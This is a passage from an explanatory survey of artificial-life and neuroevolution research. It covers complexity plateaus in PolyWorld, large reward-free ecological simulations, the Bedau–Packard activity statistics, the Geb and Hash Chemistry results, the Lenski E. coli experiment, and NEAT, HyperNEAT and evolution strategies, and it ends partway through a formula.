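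Each of the ten pairs lasted 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations. For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster under natural selection than under random reproduction, but then it levelled off under natural selection. By about step 7,000 the randomly bred brains had overtaken the naturally selected ones, and from about step 8,000 they stayed significantly more complex until the end. Complexity averaged 0.33 under random reproduction and 0.275 under natural selection.

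Yaeger and colleagues concluded that the creatures had evolved a way of life that was good enough. The starting creatures could not sustain their numbers, so selection favoured changes that helped them do so. Once they could, most further changes were harmful, so selection kept brains as they were. In three of the ten runs, however, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new or better behaviour had evolved and spread. Plateaus in PolyWorld were therefore not always permanent, and a shorter experiment would have missed these later rises.

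Complexity plateaued because natural selection stopped favouring more of it, well before brains became as complex as PolyWorld's genetic code allowed. When the researchers used complexity itself as the fitness function, the average reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level under natural selection. But these creatures mostly spun around, which would not have helped them survive. Yaeger (2009) also reported that complexity went along with better-adapted behaviour only when natural selection had produced it, not when it came from random change or a fitness function.

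Williams and Yaeger (2017), in *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model*, found a similar pattern in a different measure, how close the brains were to chaos, where small differences in neural activity grow until the activity becomes unpredictable. Natural selection moved the brains towards chaos until the population could sustain itself, and then the trend stopped, with the brains still well short of chaos.

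If the brains stopped advancing because their world was too easy, they should advance further in a harder one. *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a dissertation on PolyWorld, found evidence of this. Several measures of brain structure and activity increased more as conditions became more difficult. In a separate simulation, described in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved the brains of simple creatures that had to cross a maze as fast as possible. Over tens of thousands of generations, the minimum complexity found at each level of performance rose with performance, which suggests that better navigation required a more complex brain.

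The range of brains in such experiments was nevertheless narrow. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) notes that studies of evolved network structure have typically restricted network size, while studies of network size have paid less attention to structure. Experiments that restrict size can show that a task favours more complex wiring, but not how far evolution would go if brains were free to grow.

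### Harder ground

Sims's creatures mostly moved over flat ground, where bodies made of a few blocks were enough. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, tested whether more difficult ground leads to more complex bodies. They compared a flat surface that gave good grip with 49 "icy" worlds, in which creatures had to cross a row of slippery blocks. The height and spacing of these blocks varied from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres. Since the tops gave no grip, a creature could move only by reaching into the gaps and pushing.

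Small evolving networks generated the body plans. Each network took the coordinates of a point in space and gave a number, and the body filled the points where the number was high enough. Because the networks combined symmetrical and repeating functions, they readily produced symmetrical and repeating shapes. The program then made a mirror image of the shape and joined the two halves with a hinge. Auerbach and Bongard measured complexity by how much the angles on the body's surface varied, and they kept the nervous system very simple so that differences would show up in the body.

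They ran 9,800 trials, with 100 in each icy world and a matching 100 on flat ground. Bodies became more complex in almost every world, and did so faster than under random reproduction with the same number of reproductive events. But the icy worlds did not consistently produce more complex bodies than flat ground did.

This changed in a second set of trials, where selection favoured creatures that moved far and also had simple bodies. Many of the icy worlds now produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground did. In the earlier trials, bodies could become complicated for no particular reason, which hid the effect of the environment, but now complexity lasted only where it helped a creature move. Animals probably face a similar trade-off.

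Harder environments did not always produce more complex bodies. Where the blocks were tall and far apart, creatures got stuck in the gaps whatever their shape. Since hardly any could move further than the others, selection mainly favoured simplicity, and bodies ended up simpler than on flat ground. A challenge needs to be hard enough to reward a better design, but easy enough that a slight improvement makes a difference. Auerbach and Bongard also noted that another measure, mechanical complexity, had fallen in the same environments where body shapes had become more complex. Richer surroundings can therefore favour one kind of complexity at the expense of another, and the results for bodies may not carry over to brains.

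The way genes describe a body or brain may matter too. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a developmental encoding can help start a rise in complexity in a system without a fitness score. In this kind of encoding, genes give rules for growing a structure, as they did for Sims's creatures, instead of listing its parts. Selection by survival constraints alone did not start the rise. The encoding did when combined with a method that gives new kinds of network time to improve before they compete with the whole population. If the result holds up, it supports the missing-ingredient reading, because the researchers changed the mechanism and not the size of the world.

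### A world with programmable machines

According to Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) in *JaxLife*, Alastair Channon's Geb, another world of evolving agents, was the first simulation claimed to have passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution. But they considered Geb, Tierra and Avida relatively simple. They thought earlier worlds for intelligent agents offered too little to do, because no agent in them could discuss mathematics or build an advanced machine, however clever it became. They wanted a world in which culture and technology could in principle keep accumulating.

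JaxLife leaves out most of physics and the evolution of bodies. Its agents move around a map, eat the energy that grows there, send messages and reproduce. They can also change the land so that it yields more energy. Their neural networks have memory, so an agent can respond differently to the same situation depending on what happened before. The map also contains robots, which use no energy and act more often than the agents. An agent can reprogram a robot by sending it a message.

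The robots can in principle do any computation. Lu and colleagues proved this by arranging robots by hand to carry out Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of 0s and 1s that can do any computation if the row is long enough. They also designed robots that carried agents around or made large areas more fertile. Complex technology is therefore possible in JaxLife, but agents would evolve the ability to build it only if the early steps also helped them survive or reproduce.

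In runs of 65,536 steps with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents at first behaved more or less at random. Later they created diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, and robots moved along the same strips and helped increase food production. Energy use rose sharply, but then the strips collapsed and it fell again. Lu and colleagues describe this as simple agriculture and tool use, though the agents did not build anything more advanced from it.

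They also compared runs with between 32 and 256 agents. No large patterns formed on the map when there were very few agents, but the strips appeared when there were more. Complexity did not simply rise with the number of agents, however. Energy use per agent was fairly steady in the smaller populations. With 256 agents, energy use per agent repeatedly rose and crashed as they used up their main source of food, and the land tended to become less fertile.

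In most JaxLife runs, the agents' behaviour gradually became more sensitive to messages, but with 256 agents it stayed almost unaffected by them. The sensitivity in runs with fewer agents does not show that the messages carried useful information, because agents could also react to meaningless signals. Results also varied greatly with the starting conditions, so this comparison can suggest how population size affects evolution in JaxLife but cannot establish a general rule.

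### Larger worlds without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tested world size more thoroughly in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their worlds ranged from a grid of 64 by 64 squares to one of 1024 by 1024, which has 256 times the area. They increased the starting population in proportion and kept the rules the same. The agents had no task and received no reward. Most runs lasted two million steps unless the population died out first.

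An agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of. Every action uses up water and energy. Energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes. To reproduce, an agent has to collect enough biomass for its child. When an agent dies, everything it carries stays on its square.

Each agent has a neural network that turns what it senses into a choice of action, using about 22,000 adjustable numbers called weights. The agent can rest, move, turn, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack. All agents in the main experiments sense their own condition and the resources on their square. Some also have a compass, and some can see the surrounding seven-by-seven patch. A child inherits its parent's weights with small random changes. Its weights then stay fixed for life, and its network has no memory of earlier steps.

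The main experiment took place on a beach. Agents that started on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of these wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died there. These deaths gradually moved biomass from the water to the land, until too little remained in the water to support the population. In a typical run on the 256 by 256 grid without compasses, the last agent died around step 185,000.

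By then the land held a large supply of food for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water. In a similar run with compasses, some agents began making such trips at around step 150,000. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end. Bejjani and colleagues counted this long-distance foraging as having evolved when uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10 percent below its previous peak. They made four runs for each combination of grid size and senses:

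| Grid | Starting agents | With compass: foraging | With compass: extinct | Without compass: foraging | Without compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

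One population on the smallest grid evolved foraging and later died out anyway, so it appears in both columns.

Four runs are not many, so the researchers did 192 more on the 128 and 512 grids. Populations on the smaller grid went extinct at about 25 times the rate of those on the larger one. Foraging evolved on the larger grid at about six times the rate on the smaller one. A compass raised the rate at which foraging evolved about 35-fold.

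Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world helps only by giving evolution more chances, as many small worlds would. They compared four runs on the 512 grid with 16 on the 256 grid and 64 on the 128 grid, so each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. When agents had compasses, foraging evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. In the smallest worlds it evolved unreliably, and many populations died out. Dividing the same space into separate worlds therefore made evolution less successful.

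On the 256 grid, the starting number of agents had little effect on how often foraging evolved. Populations that started with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents approached a similar size within 50,000 steps, because the resources could support only so many. More biomass, which supported a larger population throughout the run, did make foraging more likely.

Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a larger sustained population produces more mutations and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. A successful type of agent also takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves other types time to develop. The senior researcher, Aaron Walsman, similarly said in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that large populations have more time to recover from early disasters.

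Cicala and colleagues' self-replicating programs, by contrast, had gained little from larger populations alone. The two results are compatible. Computing a cubic was too big a step for programs that had not first solved something simpler, however many programs there were. Agents with a compass could evolve walking to and from the water fairly easily, and did so even in two of the four smallest worlds. A large world helped mainly by keeping the population alive long enough for this behavior to evolve.

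The shape of the land affected how easily foraging evolved. On the 512 grid, agents with compasses evolved foraging in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four beside a lake. The researchers think this is because an agent on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no such simple rule works in the other two landscapes. Following that rule requires a compass, but no map of the surroundings or memory of the outward route.

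The largest populations lived in an ocean world where agents could attack each other. On the largest grid, populations of agents that could see averaged about 63,000, compared with about 23,000 for blind agents. Sighted agents moved less and ate more often than blind ones. They rarely attacked, and made about three kills for every four attacks.

Sight was a greater advantage in larger worlds, but only because blind agents did worse there. Blind populations used about 35 percent of all biomass on the 128 grid and 15 percent on the largest grid, while sighted populations used about 41 and 37 percent. Blind agents may have done worse because they tended to gather in the corners, which make up a smaller part of a large world.

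The experiments give the scale reading limited support. Larger worlds made a useful behaviour much more reliable, but the scale reading also predicts that evolution should get further before it stops. In the typical beach run with compasses, foraging had cleared the land by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable for the other 1.8 million steps. On the largest beach, biomass later built up again at the ends and groups of agents evolved foraging again. The researchers did not report a series of increasingly complex skills.

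The agents' design also limited what could evolve. Evolution could change how an agent used a compass but could not add one. Widening the field of view from seven squares to nine made little difference, and the researchers suggest this was because an agent without memory can rarely use information about distant squares. The agents also could not learn during their lives, since their weights were fixed and they kept no record of the past. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so these agents could not have evolved it however large their world was.

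Walsman has asked what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and whether that would require an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one. His group is now running its simulations across several processors to make the worlds even larger. To evolve an octopus, the group would also have to give its agents some way to remember and learn. Agents in PolyWorld and JaxLife had this, but in far smaller populations.

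## Measuring whether evolution keeps producing novelty

PolyWorld's brains stopped becoming more complex and then, in three runs out of ten, started again. Whether a run appears to have reached a plateau depends on what researchers count and how long they watch. Random mutation keeps producing new genomes, so a count of new genomes would never level off. A short run may also show only a start-up phase. *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II* (2018) reports twelve runs of 300,000 steps in Swarm Chemistry, a simulation of moving particles whose rules of motion evolve. Earlier studies had followed it for at most 30,000 steps, and the longer runs suggested that those studies might have covered only the opening phase. In the six runs with one of the two patterns of disturbance, the particles did not maintain any large-scale structure.

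### Evolutionary activity

In the early 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way to separate useful novelty from the rest. An innovation matters, on their view, if it persists and organisms go on using it. Researchers first choose what to treat as components, which may be genes, whole genomes or families of species. They then attach a counter to each one. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used the simplest counter, a component's age. The activity *a*ᵢ(*t*) of component *i* is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, and it drops to zero if the component dies out. Four statistics follow from it:

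- Diversity, *D*(*t*), is the number of components present at time *t*.
- Total activity is *A*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*).
- Mean activity is *Ā*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) / *D*(*t*).
- New activity is *N*(*t*) = (1 / *D*(*t*)) × Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*), where the sum includes only components whose activity lies between two limits, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The lower limit excludes components that may have survived by luck, and the upper limit excludes old ones.

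Suppose variants A and B exist in generation 1. B dies out after generation 2, and C appears in generation 3. Suppose also that a variant counts as a new success in the generation when its activity reaches exactly 3.

| Generation | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
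| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

B never affects new activity because it died before reaching the lower limit of three generations. Variants can also survive by chance, so Bedau and Packard's method needs a control to show how long chance alone can keep them alive. Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation, with the same timing of births and deaths but random selection. Yaeger and colleagues later used a similar control on PolyWorld's brains. The lower limit *a*₀ is close to the age at which a component is equally likely to come from the shadow or the real run. In one simulation, that age was about 210,000 time steps.

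The researchers also subtract the shadow's activity from that of the real run. Without this step, a world where evolution has stopped could look very active. If mutation stops and one genome fills the population, that genome ages by one at every step, so mean activity rises forever although nothing new evolves. The shadow's mean activity rises just as fast, so the difference is zero.

For Bedau and colleagues, a statistic *f* is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the limit:

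lim (*t* → ∞) sup *f*(*t*) / *t* > 0

It is positive if its average over time stays above zero. Under the first definition, diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it would never stop growing, because the ratio √*t* / *t* shrinks to zero. Nobody can take a limit from a finite run, so researchers check whether the curve is still climbing when the run ends.

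### Artificial systems and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and exchange genes. Echo seemed an especially promising candidate. They compared it with two catalogues of fossils since the Cambrian explosion, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. They sorted the results into three classes:

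| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all the neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates or very little interaction |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

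Echo never reached class 3 at any of the settings Bedau and colleagues tried for mutation, interaction and the resources needed to stay alive. An earlier study by the same group, *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had compared two other artificial systems, including the Tierra-like Evita, with the fossil record. Neither showed the strong rise in diversity and total activity seen in the fossils. Bedau and colleagues concluded that Echo, and perhaps every other artificial system, lacked some important characteristic of the biosphere.

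Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), offered an explanation closer to the scale reading. Space and energy set a ceiling on the diversity of every evolving system. Life on Earth is probably far below its ceiling, since most of the sunlight reaching the planet goes unused. Artificial worlds typically fill up and use all the available energy. Maley thought Tierra reached its ceiling while it was still settling down from its starting conditions, so researchers saw only what happened afterwards. If this is right, the comparison was between a young biosphere and simulations that were already full. Diversity also cannot exceed the number of individuals, and Echo ran on a single site with a fixed supply of food.

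The fossil evidence is also less clear than it looks in the table. Bedau and colleagues ran no shadow for the fossils, arguing that badly adapted families would seldom have lasted long enough to leave a trace. They acknowledged that more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the rise. *Diversity Evolution* notes that the diversity of marine animals, the best-documented case, stayed on a plateau during the Paleozoic, from 540 to 300 million years ago, and accelerated only after the end of the Permian. An observer who had sampled only the Paleozoic seas could have put them in class 2. Researchers can therefore infer little from a plateau about what a system can do later unless they also know why growth stopped.

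### Geb and the meaning of a pass

Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test. Its agents have evolved neural networks, and they fight and mate on a small grid. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon counted as components only the parts of the genetic rules that the agents used to grow their networks. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, new activity stayed positive and total activity kept climbing.

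Geb passed the test in a different way from the biosphere. With at most 400 agents and 20 neurons in each network, its diversity had to be bounded. Mean activity grew instead, because useful genes stayed in the population and aged while new ones joined them. Channon compares this to the many genes that humans share with mice, flies and plants. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this kind of growth as a possibility but never observed it.

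After passing the test, Channon found two faults in it. First, a single immortal component can raise the mean by itself. If nine components each last one step and a tenth survives for a million, mean activity is about 100,000, although the typical component has an activity of 1. Channon therefore used the median as well. Second, the shadow evolves at random for millions of steps and drifts away from the population it is supposed to match. Channon therefore reset the shadow to a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A component then gains a point when it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses one when the reverse happens. In the example above, if A had also survived four of its five generations under random selection, its score would be 1 instead of 5.

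Geb also passed the stricter test in fifteen of twenty runs. The population effectively died out in three of the other runs, and the only remaining species stopped reproducing in the other two. Channon attributed both kinds of failure to the small population.

It is much less clear what the agents were getting better at. The first dominant species in every run turned in circles while trying to kill and mate. Then "rebels" evolved, which could turn towards these agents and attack them. More species seemed to follow, but Channon could say only that they were similar to the earlier ones but not the same. The later networks were too complicated to interpret. Channon called this a significant weakness and suggested giving agents evolvable bodies, as Sims had, to make their behavior visible.

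Maley had already raised a more general doubt by trying to pass the test with models that were as simple as possible. In one of them, parasites with 32-bit genomes spread across a grid of hosts, each with a fixed 32-bit pattern, and a parasite did better the more of its host's bits it matched. Maley judged that this model showed unbounded activity, although its parasites did nothing but match bits. He took the "underwhelming success" as a sign that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured. Channon rejected the result because Maley had examined only the early growth of the models, and this one had less new activity than its shadow. Maley had assumed that the model's new activity would later overtake the shadow's.

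Channon was right about that model, and the test has since proved hard to pass with systems that are clearly not lifelike. Andrew Stout and Lee Spector deliberately tried and failed. They found that systems with simple fitness functions tend either to innovate or to keep what they have, and the test requires both. Maley's doubt still applies to Geb, though, in a weaker form. The statistics show that new genes kept arising that selection retained, but not whether those genes made any agent cleverer or even made its behaviour look different.

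Few other systems have done as well on these tests. In 2026 de Pinho and Sinapayen, in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's procedure to a world of agents that inherit traits such as speed and lifespan and eat one another. Before they subtracted the shadow, total activity seemed unbounded in eight of twenty runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight; afterward, no run passed. They list classifying the curves by eye as a limitation and note that counting species instead of genes might have given a different result.

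### Other definitions of open-endedness

In July 2015 researchers met in York to compare their ideas of open-ended evolution. In their report, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), concluded that there is more than one kind. They distinguished two broad groups of signs that an observer could look for:

- **Continuing adaptive novelty.** Evolution may keep producing new adaptations, new kinds of entity, or improvements in the ability to evolve. It may also produce major transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole, as cells did in animals.
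- **Continuing growth in complexity.** The most complex organisms may become more complex, or the interactions between organisms may, as when a food web gains new links.

A system can show one of these without the others. Several speakers also pointed out that major transitions cannot continue forever in a finite world, because each one produces fewer, larger individuals.

Taylor and colleagues separated novelty of degree from novelty of kind. If an agent evolves a new speed within a range the programmer set, that is novelty of degree. The first wing was novelty of kind because it did not belong to any existing range. Many of the artificial systems discussed in York had shown only novelty of degree. The activity statistics are poorly suited to detecting novelty of kind because researchers must choose in advance which components to count. The computer scientist David Ackley objected that the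 statistics would therefore miss major transitions. Bedau and colleagues had answered a similar worry by arguing that a big enough change should also show up at lower levels. The origin of animals, for example, would cause a burst of activity among cell types.

Workshop participants also disagreed about why artificial systems plateau. Some thought researchers should assume that the systems are unbounded and only need more time and space, until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Others believed the systems lacked conditions that open-ended evolution requires. Better definitions did not settle this disagreement between the scale and missing-ingredient readings.

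Emily Dolson, then at Michigan State University, suggested asking what stops a system from doing interesting things. She named four barriers, which concern change in the population, entirely new strategies, the complexity of the most complex individual, and meaningful diversity. Dolson and colleagues later based MODES (Measurements of Open-Ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) on these four barriers. MODES counts only types whose descendants survive for a set time, which excludes most of the harmful mutants that appear and vanish.

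Measuring change, novelty and complexity separately makes it easier to see where a system has stalled than a single score for open-endedness would. When the numbers of hosts and parasites in Tierra rose and fell in cycles, the population changed without producing anything new. When a new parasite evolved, it was novel but often had a shorter program.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that also covers systems that do not evolve. It concerns an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, strategies or organisms, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error about item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

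- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ for which E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- **Learnability.** Whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Having seen more of the series always helps.

Random static on a television does not keep producing novelty, because once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely, pictures further ahead are no harder to predict than the next one. Repeatedly switching to arbitrary new channels does produce novelty, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. Whether a series can be learned from also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of new aircraft designs unpredictable and learn nothing from them, whereas an engineering student could learn from each one.

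No observer can watch forever, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon. A system may be open-ended over a month but not over a year, which is how they judge the game-playing agent AdA. A time horizon suits simulated evolution well because researchers can check a claim about a limited period, but not one about infinity. Tierra was arguably open-ended for as long as its parasites and hosts kept surprising Ray.

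Unlike the activity statistics, the definition does not control for chance. A counter that moves one place left or right at random at each step meets both conditions. The best guess about its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps in between. The error grows the further ahead the observer predicts and shrinks as the observer sees more of the counter's movement. A gene drifting under random mutation could qualify in the same way. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is worth predicting, and in such cases the result depends mostly on that choice.

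Their examples also include a system that is open-ended but not generally intelligent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could only play that game. They count it as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones.

### Growth without cognition

Hash Chemistry, a family of models begun by the complexity researcher Hiroki Sayama, shows how far novelty and size can grow without intelligence. It scores patterns of any size with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each input into an arbitrary-looking number, so the same pattern always gets the same score. There are vastly more large patterns than small ones, so there is usually a larger pattern with a higher score still to be found.

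In the version of *Hash Chemistry* that Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied most closely, the patterns are connected groups of coloured cells on a square grid. The computer picks two occupied cells at random and finds the pattern each belongs to. It then copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with occasional mutations and deaths of single cells.

On grids of up to 300 by 300 cells, the average pattern size settled at two or three cells. Yet in runs of 20,000 steps on a 200 by 200 grid, the number of different patterns that had been copied kept rising without clearly levelling off. These runs would therefore count as open-ended if novelty were the measure, even though pattern size had plateaued.

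On larger grids, patterns often grew explosively, as they did in seven of ten runs at 400 by 400. Each time, a single pattern came to cover about 65 percent of the grid. This happened because the computer chose competitors by picking cells rather than patterns. A pattern that held a fraction *p* of the occupied cells therefore entered a contest with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A pattern with 1 percent of the cells took part in about 2 percent of contests, and one with 10 percent took part in 19 percent. Larger patterns got more chances to copy themselves, and so grew larger still. On small grids, the edges cut off the copies before any pattern could get far enough ahead. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, the explosion occurred in 29 of 30 runs, on small grids as well as large ones.

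The researchers use size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity, and by that measure complexity had grown enormously. But the growth produced nothing resembling cognition, since the patterns have no senses or memory and make no choices. A pattern of 80,000 cells is no better at solving problems than a pattern of three. The hash function also doesn't reward building an ability step by step, as Avida did with the stepping stones that led to EQU, because a small change to a pattern produces an unrelated score.

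This is awkward for a simple version of the scale reading. A larger world did produce a dramatic change, but the result was a pattern that was good at taking up space. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) reports something similar in Lenia, a world of smoothly changing patterns that can move, repair themselves and chase one another. Large runs began with a varied and creative phase, but fast-expanding patterns gradually took over, even though Chan had added a rule that killed the inside of any pattern that grew too big. When expanding is the easiest way for a pattern to leave copies, selection does not favour cleverer ones.

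### Bacteria in flasks

All these measurements can be compared with evolution in real organisms. In 1988 Richard Lenski, the biologist who later studied EQU in Avida, put the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks of sugar solution. Every day researchers move one percent of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double six or seven times before the sugar runs out, reaching several hundred million cells. The populations have passed 75,000 generations, which implies tens of trillions of births in all. By comparison, the EQU experiment ran for about 16,000 generations, with 3,600 programs in each population.

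The bacteria's fitness is still rising, and Taylor and colleagues report that a power law best describes the increase. Such a curve can keep slowing without ever reaching a ceiling. For example, if fitness grew with the tenth root of time, doubling it would take about a thousand times as many generations as had already passed. Such growth would count as bounded under the strict definition of Bedau and colleagues, although few biologists would call it a plateau.

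Other kinds of novelty have also appeared. In some flasks, different types of bacteria coexist, and in at least one case, one type feeds on what another releases. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. The citrate had been in the flasks from the beginning. Taylor and colleagues say the change amounted to a new species, and an experiment that stopped at generation 30,000 would have missed it.

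Nothing like a nervous system has evolved in any of the flasks, and nobody expected it to. The cells live in a stirred liquid with very few kinds of food, where a brain would use energy without helping them. Bacteria also have the same chemistry available to them as all other life, so they cannot have failed to evolve brains because the laws of their world lack a necessary mechanism. A simulation that is smaller, simpler and shorter than this experiment would probably fail to produce intelligence whichever of the three readings is correct.

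The experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that a plain environment is enough to explain why digital evolution stalls. The flasks are about as monotonous as Tierra's memory, but the bacteria have kept adapting for decades. One likely reason is that a bacterium has thousands of genes, which give it many more ways to get slightly better at the same task than an 80-instruction program has. Some digital organisms may also keep adapting, however. Taylor and colleagues mention early results in which fitness in Avida's standard environment keeps rising without approaching a limit.

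## Evolving neural networks for set tasks

Neuroevolution means setting the weights or structure of neural networks by mutation and selection. Most researchers in the field want a network to do a particular job, such as steering a robot or playing a video game, and write a fitness function to match, whereas the bacteria in Lenski's flasks only have to reproduce. A set task makes progress easy to measure and allows a direct comparison with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

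Gradient descent relies on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Backpropagation calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network from its errors, and training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces those errors. Neuroevolution needs only a score for each network, so it also works when nobody can calculate a gradient directly, as can happen when the score comes from a game or a physics simulator.

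### Growing networks with NEAT

Neuroevolution researchers traditionally fixed a network's structure in advance and evolved only its weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that evolves both. A run starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations can change weights, add a connection, or split an existing connection with a new neuron.

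Networks with different structures are hard to crossbreed. Suppose one parent has neurons in the order A, B, C, and another has the same neurons in the order C, B, A. Both do the same computation, but a child that inherits its first two neurons from the first parent and its third from the second gets A, B and A, with no C. NEAT avoids this by giving each connection a number when it first appears. Descendants keep the number, so the program can match connections that have the same origin.

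New parts also tend to lower a network's score at first, because their weights have had no time to adjust. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, which gives new structures some protection from competition. The distance between two networks is

δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W*

*E* and *D* count the connections that only one of the two networks has. *E* covers those newer than every connection in the other network, and *D* covers the rest. *W* is the average difference in weight between matching connections. *N* is the number of connections in the larger network, or 1 if both are small. The three constants set how much each part counts. Stanley and Miikkulainen used constants of 1, 1 and 0.4 and a threshold of 3 in most of their experiments. Two small networks with *E* = 1, *D* = 2 and *W* = 0.5 are then 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2 apart, so they belong to different species. The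 program also divides each network's score by the size of its species, which makes it hard for one species to take over.

The main test was a cart with two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. A network had to push the cart so that both poles stayed up for 100,000 steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. When the networks received the speeds of the cart and poles as inputs, NEAT needed 3,600 trials on average, compared with 80,000 for an older method that kept the network's structure fixed. Without those inputs, a network needs memory to work out the speeds from earlier positions. In this version, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials and the next best method about 169,000.

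Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT to test which ones mattered. On the easier version of the task, populations with a fixed layer of ten hidden neurons failed in 80 percent of runs, and populations not divided into species failed in 25 percent. The full method never failed. Population size and scoring were the same throughout, so the mechanism made the difference, not scale. This favours the missing-ingredient reading, though only on a small problem. The successful networks had at most four hidden neurons, and a network that can already balance both poles gains nothing from adding more.

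NEAT is still in use. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) applies it to deciding where electric delivery vehicles should charge.

### Large networks from short descriptions

NEAT lists every connection separately, so a network with a million connections needs a million genes. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) presented HyperNEAT, which avoids this by giving every neuron a position in space. NEAT then evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Auerbach and Bongard later generated the bodies of their creatures in a similar way.

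Suppose the small network has evolved the rule that nearby neurons connect strongly and distant ones weakly. This rule sets 10,000 weights when applied to two sheets of 10 by 10 neurons, and 6.25 million when applied to two sheets of 50 by 50, with no further evolution. Stanley and colleagues produced networks of more than eight million connections that could perform a visual discrimination task. But evolution had searched only among the small networks that set these weights, so the weights were far from independent. The method suits tasks where a regular pattern of connections works well, and helps less where many weights have to be exceptions to the pattern.

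### Evolution strategies

The original evolution strategies, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a later version that combines the results of many offspring. In each round, the program makes many randomly altered copies of one parent network, scores them all, and moves the parent's weights according to the results:

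θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α × (1 / (*n*σ)) × Σ *F*ᵢ εᵢ

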